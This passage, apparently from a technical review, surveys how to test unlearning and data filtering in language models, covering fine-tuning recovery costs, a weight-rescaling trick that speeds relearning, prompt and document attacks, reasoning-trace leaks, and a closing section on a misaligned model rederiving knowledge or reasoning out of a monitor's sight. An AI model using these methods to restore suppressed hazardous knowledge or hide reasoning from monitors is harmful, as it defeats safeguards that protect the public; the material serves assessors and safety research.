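A filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless text and may still miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a finer method, in which a classifier marks the individual tokens that concern the unwanted subject. The milder version, loss masking, lets the model read the marked tokens but does not train it to predict them. The stricter version, removal, also hides them from the model by replacing each one with a blank symbol.

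The researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Token filtering damaged a model's biology knowledge less than document filtering did when both made the model equally bad at medical text. Token filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, up to the largest they trained, at 1.8 billion parameters.

Their headline figure for that model is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". This measures how far the filtered model is behind an unfiltered one when its developer releases it, not how much computation an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. The researchers plotted how well unfiltered models of different sizes predicted medical text against the computation used to train them, then found the point on that curve that matched the filtered model. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as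 an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

To measure how quickly an attacker could restore the medical knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate that achieved this fastest, as a real attacker would. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took three times as many and undoing document filtering took one and a half times as many.

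The last figure fits poorly with O'Brien and colleagues' claim that document filtering withstands more than ten times as much training as other defences. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, filter and type of test. The type of test may matter most. RMU leaves a model extremely bad at predicting text on the unwanted subject, so an attacker must train the model for longer before it matches an unfiltered model on that measure, even if it regains its ability to answer exam questions almost at once. A developer could make either defence look better by choosing the measure, so an assessor should use both kinds of measure.

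An attacker could restore the knowledge in larger models with additional training equal to a smaller share of the original training. This share fell for both RMU and filtering, but faster for RMU. If the trend continues, filtering's advantage over RMU will grow with model size, but the share needed to undo either one will keep shrinking.

### Protein models

Protein sequences are easier to select than text about biology because public databases already label them by species. Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied how much filtering helps when the data is this easy to select. They trained models of the ESM-2 type, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Such a model can help a scientist predict what a mutation will do, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

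They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving out of the training data either all viral proteins or narrower groups, such as those from viruses that infect humans. In the strictest version, they also left out proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. They tested how well the models predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence, and how well the models' rankings of mutations match the measured effects.

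Removing viruses from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, unfiltered models got much better at ranking mutations in viral proteins, while filtered models improved only about 36% as much.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the computing cost at their rate of $4 per H100-hour. The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

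| Number of weights | Cost to recover prediction of hidden amino acids | Cost to recover ranking of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The amino-acid column shows the most expensive case, a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Performance on more worrying viruses cost less to restore. In the 650-million-weight model, performance on the dangerous pathogens on official control lists came back for about $4–6, and performance on influenza A had already recovered at the first check, for $2 or less. The headline price of about $80 therefore overstates the cost of restoring what a misuser would most want.

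The attack only slightly reduced the model's performance on non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth of the gap it had closed on viral ones. After further training on laboratory measurements, the recovered 3-billion-parameter model was almost indistinguishable from one that had never been filtered.

An attacker can make some progress without viral data. When the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-weight model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. The filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one, which also improved with the same training, but it was much more capable than a tester would have thought from its score at release.

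Larger models take more computation to restore, partly because each token requires more and partly because filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computation required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But they trained each model only once and used a single model design, so the exact trend is uncertain. They also caution that attacks requiring less computation may exist, and that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

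Scale AI, describing joint research with several universities and safety organisations, reports a similar problem in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Evo 2's developers left some dangerous viruses out of its training data, but Scale AI warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it. Filtering gives little protection against someone who has the weights when the missing data is public and neatly labelled. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

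### The objection that resistance depends on how the weights are scaled

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering caused the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* at all. They start from the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output for every input.

Suppose a model multiplies two of its weights together and uses only the product. The weights 3 and 4 give 12, and so do 24 and 0.5, so the two versions give the same answers. But if a training step adds 0.1 to the second weight, the product rises to 12.3 in the first version and to 14.4 in the second. The same training therefore changes the second version eight times as much.

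Language models have a similar freedom in their attention layers, which decide how strongly each token should draw on the others. The layer computes two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, and multiplies them. An attacker can multiply all the query weights by a number α and divide all the key weights by α:

W_Q → α·W_Q and W_K → W_K / α

Multiplying a model's query weights by α and dividing its key weights by α leaves its answers the same. Under plain gradient descent, however, later training proceeds as if the step size were α² times smaller for the original query weights and α² times larger for the original key weights. With α = 8, each step size changes by a factor of 64. The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no data.

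Rosati and colleagues applied this to two of the published *Deep Ignorance* models, the one without a filter and the one with the strong filter. They trained each on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, in 293 updates of four questions each, and tested it on the other 100. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model and scaling | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on the other 100 questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
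|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, although it still had all its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Later, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of training, which fits the evidence better.

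On the questions the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered model, 54.0% to 60.0%. With only 100 questions, a score can easily be five points off by chance, so the true gap might be larger or might not exist. The three runs do little to reduce this uncertainty, because they used the same 100 questions and differed only in the order of the training examples.

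The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model to make it learn faster but tested the unfiltered one only as released and in a slowed-down form. The unfiltered model may have a faster setting too, in which case filtering would still give some protection. By their own argument, an assessor should compare the fastest version of each model.

The attack was also very different from the original one. It lasted 293 updates instead of 10,000 and taught the models from exam questions instead of papers. It used the full set of biology questions, in which the longest answer is right 46% of the time. Both models could learn to pick the longest answer without learning any biology, which may have narrowed the difference between them. The simple rule about step sizes holds for plain gradient descent, but many attackers would use more elaborate training methods,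 which the researchers say need their own analysis.

The experiment adds an attack that assessors should try, but it doesn't overturn *Deep Ignorance*. Rescaling takes almost no effort, and if assessors don't try it, a developer could make a model appear tamper-resistant, deliberately or by accident, without removing any knowledge. The decisive test would repeat the full attack on papers, scaling both models several ways and tuning the learning rate for each scaling.

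Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general result, that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it at once. In their simplest example, the input X is either +1 or −1, the right answer is X itself, and the model answers a × X. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always answers 0, which reveals nothing about X. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 sets a to 1, after which the model is always right.

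Under the definition of removal that Deeb and Roger use, the finished weights must carry no information about the removed facts. A model could fully meet that definition and still have no tamper resistance. A developer who wants to promise that relearning will be slow needs evidence about the relearning itself, which no test of what the model knows at release can supply.

### Why the price says little about a model without weight access

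A misaligned model that can't change its weights can't carry out any of these attacks, whatever they cost. For this adversary, the cost would matter only as a sign of what knowledge the model already contains, and it isn't a reliable sign.

In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to recognise certain categories of news story and then made it unlearn them. The unlearned model needed about 250 steps to learn the categories again, while a copy that had never been taught them needed only about 75. Unlearning had made the model slower to retrain, so an assessor who judged by speed would have thought it knew less than the untaught copy. The two models are not perfectly matched, because the copy was worse at the categories the researchers wanted to keep. Rescaling the weights of one unlearned model then cut its relearning time from 280 steps to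 25 without changing its answers or what it knew.

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text is relevant to the risk from a misaligned model, because a company's own updates could restore suppressed knowledge. A company worried about misalignment therefore learns more from a short fine-tuning run on Wikipedia text than from 10,000 steps on virology papers.

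## Testing against people who use a hosted model

A person who uses a hosted model sends text to a company's machines and has no access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues think that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only in this setting, where people can reach the model only through interfaces the developer monitors. A user can still try to write a prompt that draws out suppressed knowledge, supply the missing knowledge in documents, or pay the company to fine-tune the model on examples the user chooses.

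### Prompts that draw out suppressed knowledge

A prompt that supplies no new facts can only bring out what is already in the weights. O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be helpful if it never learned the dangerous material. Prompt attacks therefore mainly test unlearning and refusal training. On a model trained on filtered data, they show what the filter missed. Chen and colleagues left to later work the question of how much prompting or fine-tuning could reverse their filter's effect.

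Łucki et al. and Che et al. both attacked unlearned models with prompts. Their results suggest that an attack recovers more of the unlearned knowledge when it is adapted to the defence. The studies used models with seven or eight billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest models that companies host.

To adapt an attack, a tester first needs to know what triggers the suppression. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) describe a useful way to find out in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with three unlearned versions of it on 30,000 everyday instructions. For each instruction, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's token probabilities are from another's, and then read the cases with the largest differences.

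The RMU version produced gibberish when asked to summarise a short passage about smallpox. A version unlearned with the team's own method, K-FADE, did the same when asked how a virus enters a cell. A third method, ELM, had damaged the model's ability to program, and a few lines of simple code made it change the subject. A tester can use a list of such failures to write requests that need the same knowledge but avoid the wording or format that triggers the suppression. A prompt that works against RMU may not work against ELM, so testers need to search for prompts separately for each method.

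The tester should develop the prompts on one set of questions, test them on another, and check that the prompts contain none of the target knowledge. Otherwise the test may measure knowledge the model got from the prompts. A specialist should also grade written answers.

A hosted model usually has filters around it as well. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block potentially harmful content. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. An assessor should attack the whole system, because that is what a customer faces, and then attack the unlearned model with the filters off. If the attack fails against the whole system but succeeds with the filters off, the filters are what stopped it, and the unlearning may be adding very little.

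### Documents that the person supplies

A person can also give the model the knowledge it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model produces, however well the unlearning works. They call the process "ununlearning". In their notation,

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is the material that the developer wanted gone. With a suitable prompt in front of it, the unlearned model responds to that material much as the original did.

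They illustrate this with a model that knows a few basic features of animals. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer then perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what a cat is, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them to recognise zebras. A user can therefore restore the concept in one sentence by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat.

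They apply the same reasoning to explosives. A developer could remove every use of the word "bomb", but a user could describe a substance with the right properties under another name. A model that retained enough chemistry might then work out a recipe. Removing the chemistry too would stop the model from helping with school essays.

A better unlearning method would not solve this, because even a model never trained on the material can use a definition supplied in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer also has to filter what users send and what the model returns. They expect these filters to be imperfect, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless.

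They also consider teaching the model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits. The developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal might reveal useful information. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to make a particular chemical, a malicious user learns that the chemical is worth pursuing. Gibberish from an unlearned model could reveal the same thing.

The paper contains no experiments, so while its argument shows that removal can't guarantee harmless output, it doesn't establish how much help a person could get in practice. That depends on how much missing knowledge the person has to supply. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but a laboratory procedure may depend on hundreds of facts, and a beginner may not know which of them the model lacks. Someone who can write out all the missing knowledge may not need the model. The more worrying case is someone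 who can find the right papers but needs the model to understand them.

Shumailov and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when unlearning is imperfect. But the examples that McKinney and colleagues collected suggest that crude suppression can stop a model from using a document on the suppressed subject, while a filtered model may read it without trouble. The RMU model couldn't summarise the smallpox passage even though it was in the prompt, and it returned blank lines when given a list of facts about the coronavirus. These were among the most extreme of 30,000 cases, though, and a user might avoid the effect by changing the terms in the document. The same failure would also annoy a customer who only wanted a summary of the news.

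An assessor can measure the effect of supplying a document by asking the same questions with no document, with an unrelated document of similar length, and with a relevant one. The original model should get all three versions too, to show how much of the gap between the two models the document closes. If the supposed adversary is a beginner, a beginner should search for the relevant document, because a tester with a doctorate could pick the one paper that answers the question.

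### Fine-tuning sold as a service

When a company fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer, the customer chooses the examples, but the company runs the training and keeps the resulting model, so it can modify it afterward. Li and colleagues relied on this when they left fine-tuning out of RMU's threat model. However, unlearning from scratch for every customer would be a lot of work, and McKinney and colleagues designed K-FADE partly to avoid it.

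K-FADE raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, as gradient ascent does, but it chooses the direction of each step more carefully. Suppose that changing one weight alters the model's answers on every subject, while changing another affects little besides virology. Gradient ascent might move both equally. K-FADE moves mostly the second. Each step is

θ_new = θ_old + α · G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

where g is the direction that most quickly makes the unwanted text less likely. G is a matrix that describes how much each possible change to the weights would disturb the model's output on ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions that would disturb that output and stretches it in the others. The square root keeps the size of the disturbance under control, so that each step should change the model's ordinary output by a KL divergence of about α²/2.

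For seven billion weights, the full matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. McKinney and colleagues instead use an approximation called K-FAC, and they named their method K-FAC for Distribution Erasure. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B in eight steps on a single processor.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Average KL divergence on everyday instructions |
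|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods lower WMDP scores about equally, with differences within the margin of error. But K-FADE changes the model's other answers less.

Fine-tuning undoes the unlearning. McKinney and colleagues trained the unlearned models for 200 steps of eight examples each, using Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the removed material. The models regained nearly all of the biology score they had lost. Wikipedia text alone fully restored the models unlearned with RMU and ELM. K-FADE held up best against Wikipedia text but failed against papers on related subjects.

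The company can then apply the old unlearning again:

θ_served = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

The part in brackets is the change that unlearning made to each weight. The company computes it once and stores it. If unlearning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.47, the stored change is −0.03. If that weight is 0.52 after a customer's fine-tuning, the company adds the stored change and serves the model with 0.49. This takes one addition per weight and no further training.

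In the experiments, adding the stored change lowered the biology score again, even for models that had trained directly on the removed material. K-FADE's stored change worked better than RMU's or ELM's. McKinney and colleagues write that adding the change recovers "some unlearning performance", but they plot the scores without giving numbers, so the result is better evidence for the idea than for any particular level of protection.

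The attack was also not adapted to the defence. A real customer could train for much longer than 200 steps, or look for examples that shift the weights so that the stored change no longer works. An assessor should buy fine-tuning as a customer would, have the company reapply the update, and attack the model it then serves. If the attack fails, the assessor should change the examples and try again, within the budget and time the threat model allows. The assessor should also check that the model still does the harmless job the customer paid for, because a company whose update spoils that job will be tempted to leave the update out.

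A company that filtered its pretraining data has no stored change to reapply. If a customer teaches the filtered model virology, the company has to detect the virology in the customer's training examples or unlearn it from the customer's copy afterwards. Filtering and K-FADE could therefore be useful together.

None of this works once the weights are public, because reapplying the update protects the model only if the company makes the last change before anyone uses it. A person running a downloaded copy can change it after that and has no reason to add the update. If the developer has also published the original model, that person can calculate the update and subtract it. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE isn't an effective defence against attackers who have the weights.

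### Whether filtering is worth its cost for a hosted model

A hosting company already needs to filter what users send and receive, which raises the question of whether it should also filter its training data. A statement attributed to Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, started a public argument about this in 2026. According to the statement, Anthropic looked into filtering out data on chemical and biological weapons and decided against it.

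Wei granted that if a model doesn't know about a dangerous subject, nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights. But removing only the most specific weapons information had a fairly small effect, and broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought a filter strong enough to work would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering, he wrote, but it did not give enough assurance against misuse. He preferred classifiers that monitor the conversation, which a company can update when a new jailbreak appears.

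This sounds more pessimistic than Anthropic's own research from August 2025, though the two may be consistent. Chen and colleagues' filter left two thirds of the model's above-chance WMDP accuracy in place. They also had trouble predicting which filter would work. One classifier was the most accurate on test documents written by a language model, but when they added it as a second check on real training data, the filtered model's WMDP score rose slightly.

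One commenter extended Wei's point about tools, arguing that even if a filter kept all dangerous knowledge out of the weights, a model with web access could still find that knowledge and reason about it. To prevent this, the company would have to train the model not to do so or monitor it as it works, and a company that could do either reliably would not need the filter.

The conclusion follows only if the monitoring is reliable and nobody steals the weights, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its classifiers are perfect. If a classifier misses a request and the model has to look the material up, the monitoring has another chance to catch it. Still, the argument shows that a company can't justify filtering by its effect on closed-book test results if the product can use a search engine.

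O'Brien, speaking for himself, replied that anecdotes from leading companies are useful but that people need more evidence before they change their minds. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how carefully it had filtered the data, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks. He also asked what it had replaced the discarded documents with. In his own project, replacing them with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He expects simple filters to be imprecise, but he cites *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that they can preserve knowledge of ordinary biology, at least in a small model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* adds that filtering can work despite mistakes in the labels if the developer spends enough on pretraining, which should favour large companies.

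O'Brien proposes separate models to address the loss of scientific usefulness. The company would pretrain one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. Over 99% of users would get a general version, which might know biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The company would train the other version further on the data it had filtered out and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as working biologists. Because the two versions share most of their training, this should cost far less than building two models from scratch.

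Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), a method for getting several versions of a model from one training run. Anthropic studied the method with the research company AE Studio. GRAM extends the gradient routing of Cloud and colleagues by giving each sensitive subject its own group of spare neurons, which the developer can later delete or leave in for trusted users. With four subjects, each deleted or left in, one run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions.

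In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out its subject and was about as resistant to retraining on a small amount of harmful data. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do for a user. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models, and warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

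Either approach would weaken Wei's objection about usefulness, but neither addresses his point about tools. Both give a misuser a new target, the version for vetted users. An assessor would have to test how hard it is to register under false pretences or borrow a biologist's account, as well as how much knowledge the general version retains.

### Which results apply to a misaligned model

A misaligned model also produces text, and its output becomes part of its own context. If a tester, using text alone, finds a prompt that draws out suppressed virology knowledge, the model could in principle write the same words in its notes and then continue with the answer. It would have to find the wording itself, and it would have no specialist to confirm that the answer was right. Shumailov and colleagues' argument applies more directly, since they count retrieved evidence as knowledge available to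 a model, and a definition in the model's context works equally well whether it came from a user or a search tool.

A model that can't order fine-tuning can't use attacks that rely on a fine-tuning service. K-FADE's stored update is still useful against such a model because, as McKinney and colleagues suggest, a developer can reapply it after routine training, in case that training has restored suppressed knowledge.

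The case against filtering for hosted models also depends largely on conditions specific to biology and chemistry, where many customers have good reasons to want the knowledge. Wei said the balance could be quite different for misalignment. Few customers would miss papers on how developers keep untrustworthy models under control, and he would not rule out filtering them.

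## Testing what the model can work out by reasoning alone

A model without tools or documents can still use its weights and what it writes while reasoning. It might recover unlearned knowledge in three ways. Its reasoning may lead it to a fact that unlearning suppressed but did not remove. It may deduce the fact from others that the developer left in place. Or it may detect that something is missing and work out what it is.

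An assessor can look for all of these by asking about the target knowledge, letting the model reason at length, and reading everything it writes. It is harder to tell whether the model reached a right answer by recalling a suppressed fact or by deducing it from other facts. The developer needs a better unlearning method if the model recalled the fact, but has to remove more facts if the model deduced it.

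### Facts that survive in the reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Researchers designed RMU and most other unlearning methods for models that answer straight away, and the usual WMDP score does not measure traces. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) also checked the traces of two open-weight models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Another language model judged each trace, counting it as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right one.

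| Version | Right answers, 8B model (%) | Leaking traces, 8B model (%) | Right answers, 14B model (%) | Leaking traces, 14B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.8 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| After RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| After R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 |

Judging by the models' answers, RMU worked about equally well on both, but the larger model still leaked some knowledge in almost a third of its reasoning traces. Not every leak was hazardous knowledge, because the broad standard for a leak also counts cases where a model uses ordinary biology to rule out a silly option.

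These leaks matter more for a misaligned model than for many human misusers. A company can hide the trace from its customers, but the trace is part of the model's context. The model can use a fact from the trace even if that fact never appears in its final answer.

Preventing the model from reasoning does not reliably stop leaks. When Wang and colleagues forced the 8B model to start with an empty trace, the share of leaks hardly changed (18.9%). Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) found in *R-TOFU* that restricting reasoning can even increase leaks. They added reasoning traces to TOFU's questions about invented authors, trained a model on them, and then made it unlearn some of the authors. Some models seemed to have forgotten when they reasoned normally but gave the forgotten facts when the researchers cut the reasoning short. An assessor should therefore ask the same questions with full, shortened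 and no reasoning, and report the highest leakage score.

R²MU, in the last row of the table, is Wang and colleagues' own method. It applies RMU's scrambling to reasoning traces about the hazardous material and keeps the model's activations on worked mathematics problems close to their original values. The 8B model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 86.0% to 84.2%.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) then tested R²MU on the invented authors and examined its output. On at least 95% of questions about the forgotten authors, the reasoning trace collapsed into repeated or incoherent text, usually without reaching an answer. Both results can be right, because a model may reason well about mathematics and still break down on the subject it was meant to forget. However, incoherent output about a subject does not establish that the model lacks the knowledge.

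Maccoby and Wang's alternative uses a small classifier to check the trace sentence by sentence, without changing the model's weights. When the classifier detects a forgotten fact, the system cuts the trace there, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards "I don't know", and lets the model continue. In their tests, no forgotten fact reached a final answer, and the model stayed almost as capable as before. An assessor who saw only the output would take this for excellent unlearning, although every fact is still in the weights. The protection depends on the classifier detecting the fact, and Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that it may miss one that the model spreads over several sentences.

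Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, advise against treating the gap between what the trace contains and what the answer contains as a measure of hidden knowledge. They taught a model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then unlearned only the answers. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model completed it in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers.

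They then replaced the model's trace with a short neutral sentence, leaving the weights unchanged, and the share of correct answers fell to 37%. When they repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the share to 100%. The gap evidently depends heavily on the text in the model's context. But a leaking trace is still informative. Nobody could guess the rest of an invented phrase, so a model that completes one has almost certainly drawn on its weights.

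### How reasoning helps a model to remember

Reasoning can help a model recall even simple facts that need no logical steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, allowing up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions a model got right at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it.

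They found two causes, the first of which was the extra computation that a trace allows. To isolate it, they replaced the model's trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this empty filler, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% with no reasoning, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%.

The second cause accounted for more of the benefit. Models often list related facts before they answer, and these facts seem to lead them to the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the reasoning traces, deleted any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. Listing facts can also mislead a model, because models that invented a related fact were more likely to get the final answer wrong.

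In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model stores but can't recall directly. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they stored but could not otherwise recall.

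Both experiments used ordinary models that had not undergone unlearning. Reasoning may be less effective against RMU, which disrupts the model's processing as soon as the subject comes up, than against methods that only make the right answer less likely. In either case, a quiz without reasoning is a poor test of what a reasoning model can work out.

Even a quiz that lets the model reason may understate what it can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts. Telling one model to think step by step raised its recall by a little over one percentage point, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, improved models' ability to recall facts through reasoning. An assessor could give an unlearned model this kind of training on unrelated trivia before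 asking about the target knowledge. Because the trivia contains none of the target facts, any the model then recalls were already recoverable.

### Deducing a fact from what the developer left

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Ann is Carl's grandmother. If the model still knows that Ann is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carl's father, it can work out the missing fact. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning also has to satisfy

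K \ U ⊬ k

where k is the target fact, K is everything the model knew beforehand, and U is the set of facts that the developer removed. The symbol ⊬ means that the remaining facts do not imply k under a given set of rules, such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". Wu and colleagues also want the developer to remove as little as possible. Here it is enough to remove either of the two supporting facts.

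Later work studies knowledge in which many chains of facts can lead to the same conclusion and some links are uncertain. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) represent related facts as a network, with a confidence score for each, and have a strong language model judge whether the surviving facts still support the fact the model was meant to forget. They conclude that the usual tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

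*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests unlearned models with questions that take several steps to answer. Supposedly forgotten facts could still be recovered through other lines of reasoning, sometimes more easily with a multi-step question than with a direct one. An assessor who asks only direct questions would miss these facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses the developer's task, working backwards from a target fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

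This is manageable for a family tree. It is harder in chemistry, where the supporting facts include much of what a student learns in school, as in Shumailov and colleagues' example of an explosive.

Data filtering has a related weakness, because a model can draw conclusions while it trains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". No statement identified the places, and the known cities were all more than 2,000 kilometres from each place. Afterwards, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned the bias of a coin from individual tosses, or the definition of a mathematical function from examples of its output.

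A filter that removes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact might therefore leave enough hints for the model to infer it. But the experiment made inference fairly easy, because the model saw about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, far more than scattered papers are likely to contain about one laboratory detail. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated patterns.

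GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so a filter that works on a small model may leave a larger one with enough information to infer what was removed. Both models are old, but the ability has also appeared in later work. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which models could describe the behaviour that their fine-tuning examples had taught them.

### Which knowledge a model can derive

A model can derive a fact if the fact follows from principles it still knows. Suppose it has lost the answer to how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres. If it remembers the law of falling bodies and the strength of gravity, it can calculate

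t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 20 / 9.8) ≈ 2 seconds

No amount of unlearning aimed at the answer alone will stop it from doing this.

A model can't derive an arbitrary fact by reasoning alone. Nothing it knows about literature implies the birthday of a particular novelist. Measured values are often just as hard to recover. The laws of physics determine that gallium melts at about 30°C, but no model could plausibly calculate this in its written reasoning. It would have to remember the number or look it up.

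Calderon and colleagues' results fit this distinction. They chose facts that were hard to guess, and reasoning produced the right answer for only 5–20% of the facts that the model did not appear to store. Some of those may have been stored, since their test could miss a few stored facts.

Arbitrary facts are therefore better for testing whether unlearning worked. If an unlearned model reasons for a while and then gives a string of correct dates, it almost certainly had them in its weights, but it may have deduced correct consequences of general principles. The assessor should separate questions about arbitrary facts from questions that can be answered by deduction before the test, and report the two scores separately.

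A model that never had the knowledge is a useful comparison when testing an unlearned model against either human misusers or the model itself. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested a model trained on all of TOFU except the authors that other models had to forget. It still answered a considerable share of questions about those authors correctly, probably because the invented biographies resemble one another. An unlearned model that matches this score may retain none of the knowledge it was meant to forget.

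Some knowledge falls between the falling stone and the novelist's birthday, because a model could derive it in principle but not yet in practice. Roger gives the example of recursion, a programming technique in which a function calls itself. He thought that the models of 2024 could not reinvent it from scratch, especially without room to write out their reasoning. An assessor should repeat tests of such knowledge on each new model, because a model that reasons better might be able to derive it even if the filter hasn't changed.

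Much of what a misaligned model would want is of this kind. Roger hopes that monitors would catch the model rediscovering such ideas, but this depends on how far models can reason without writing anything down. *Think Fast* (2026) measured this by making models answer immediately and checking how long the tasks they completed take people. The best models completed tasks that take people just over three minutes with 50% reliability, and this length had doubled about every 373 days. The median projection passes 25 minutes by the end of the decade. Three-minute tasks leave little room for planning a takeover, but a model that can do them could take one step of a deduction without a monitor seeing it.

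### Whether a model can notice the gap

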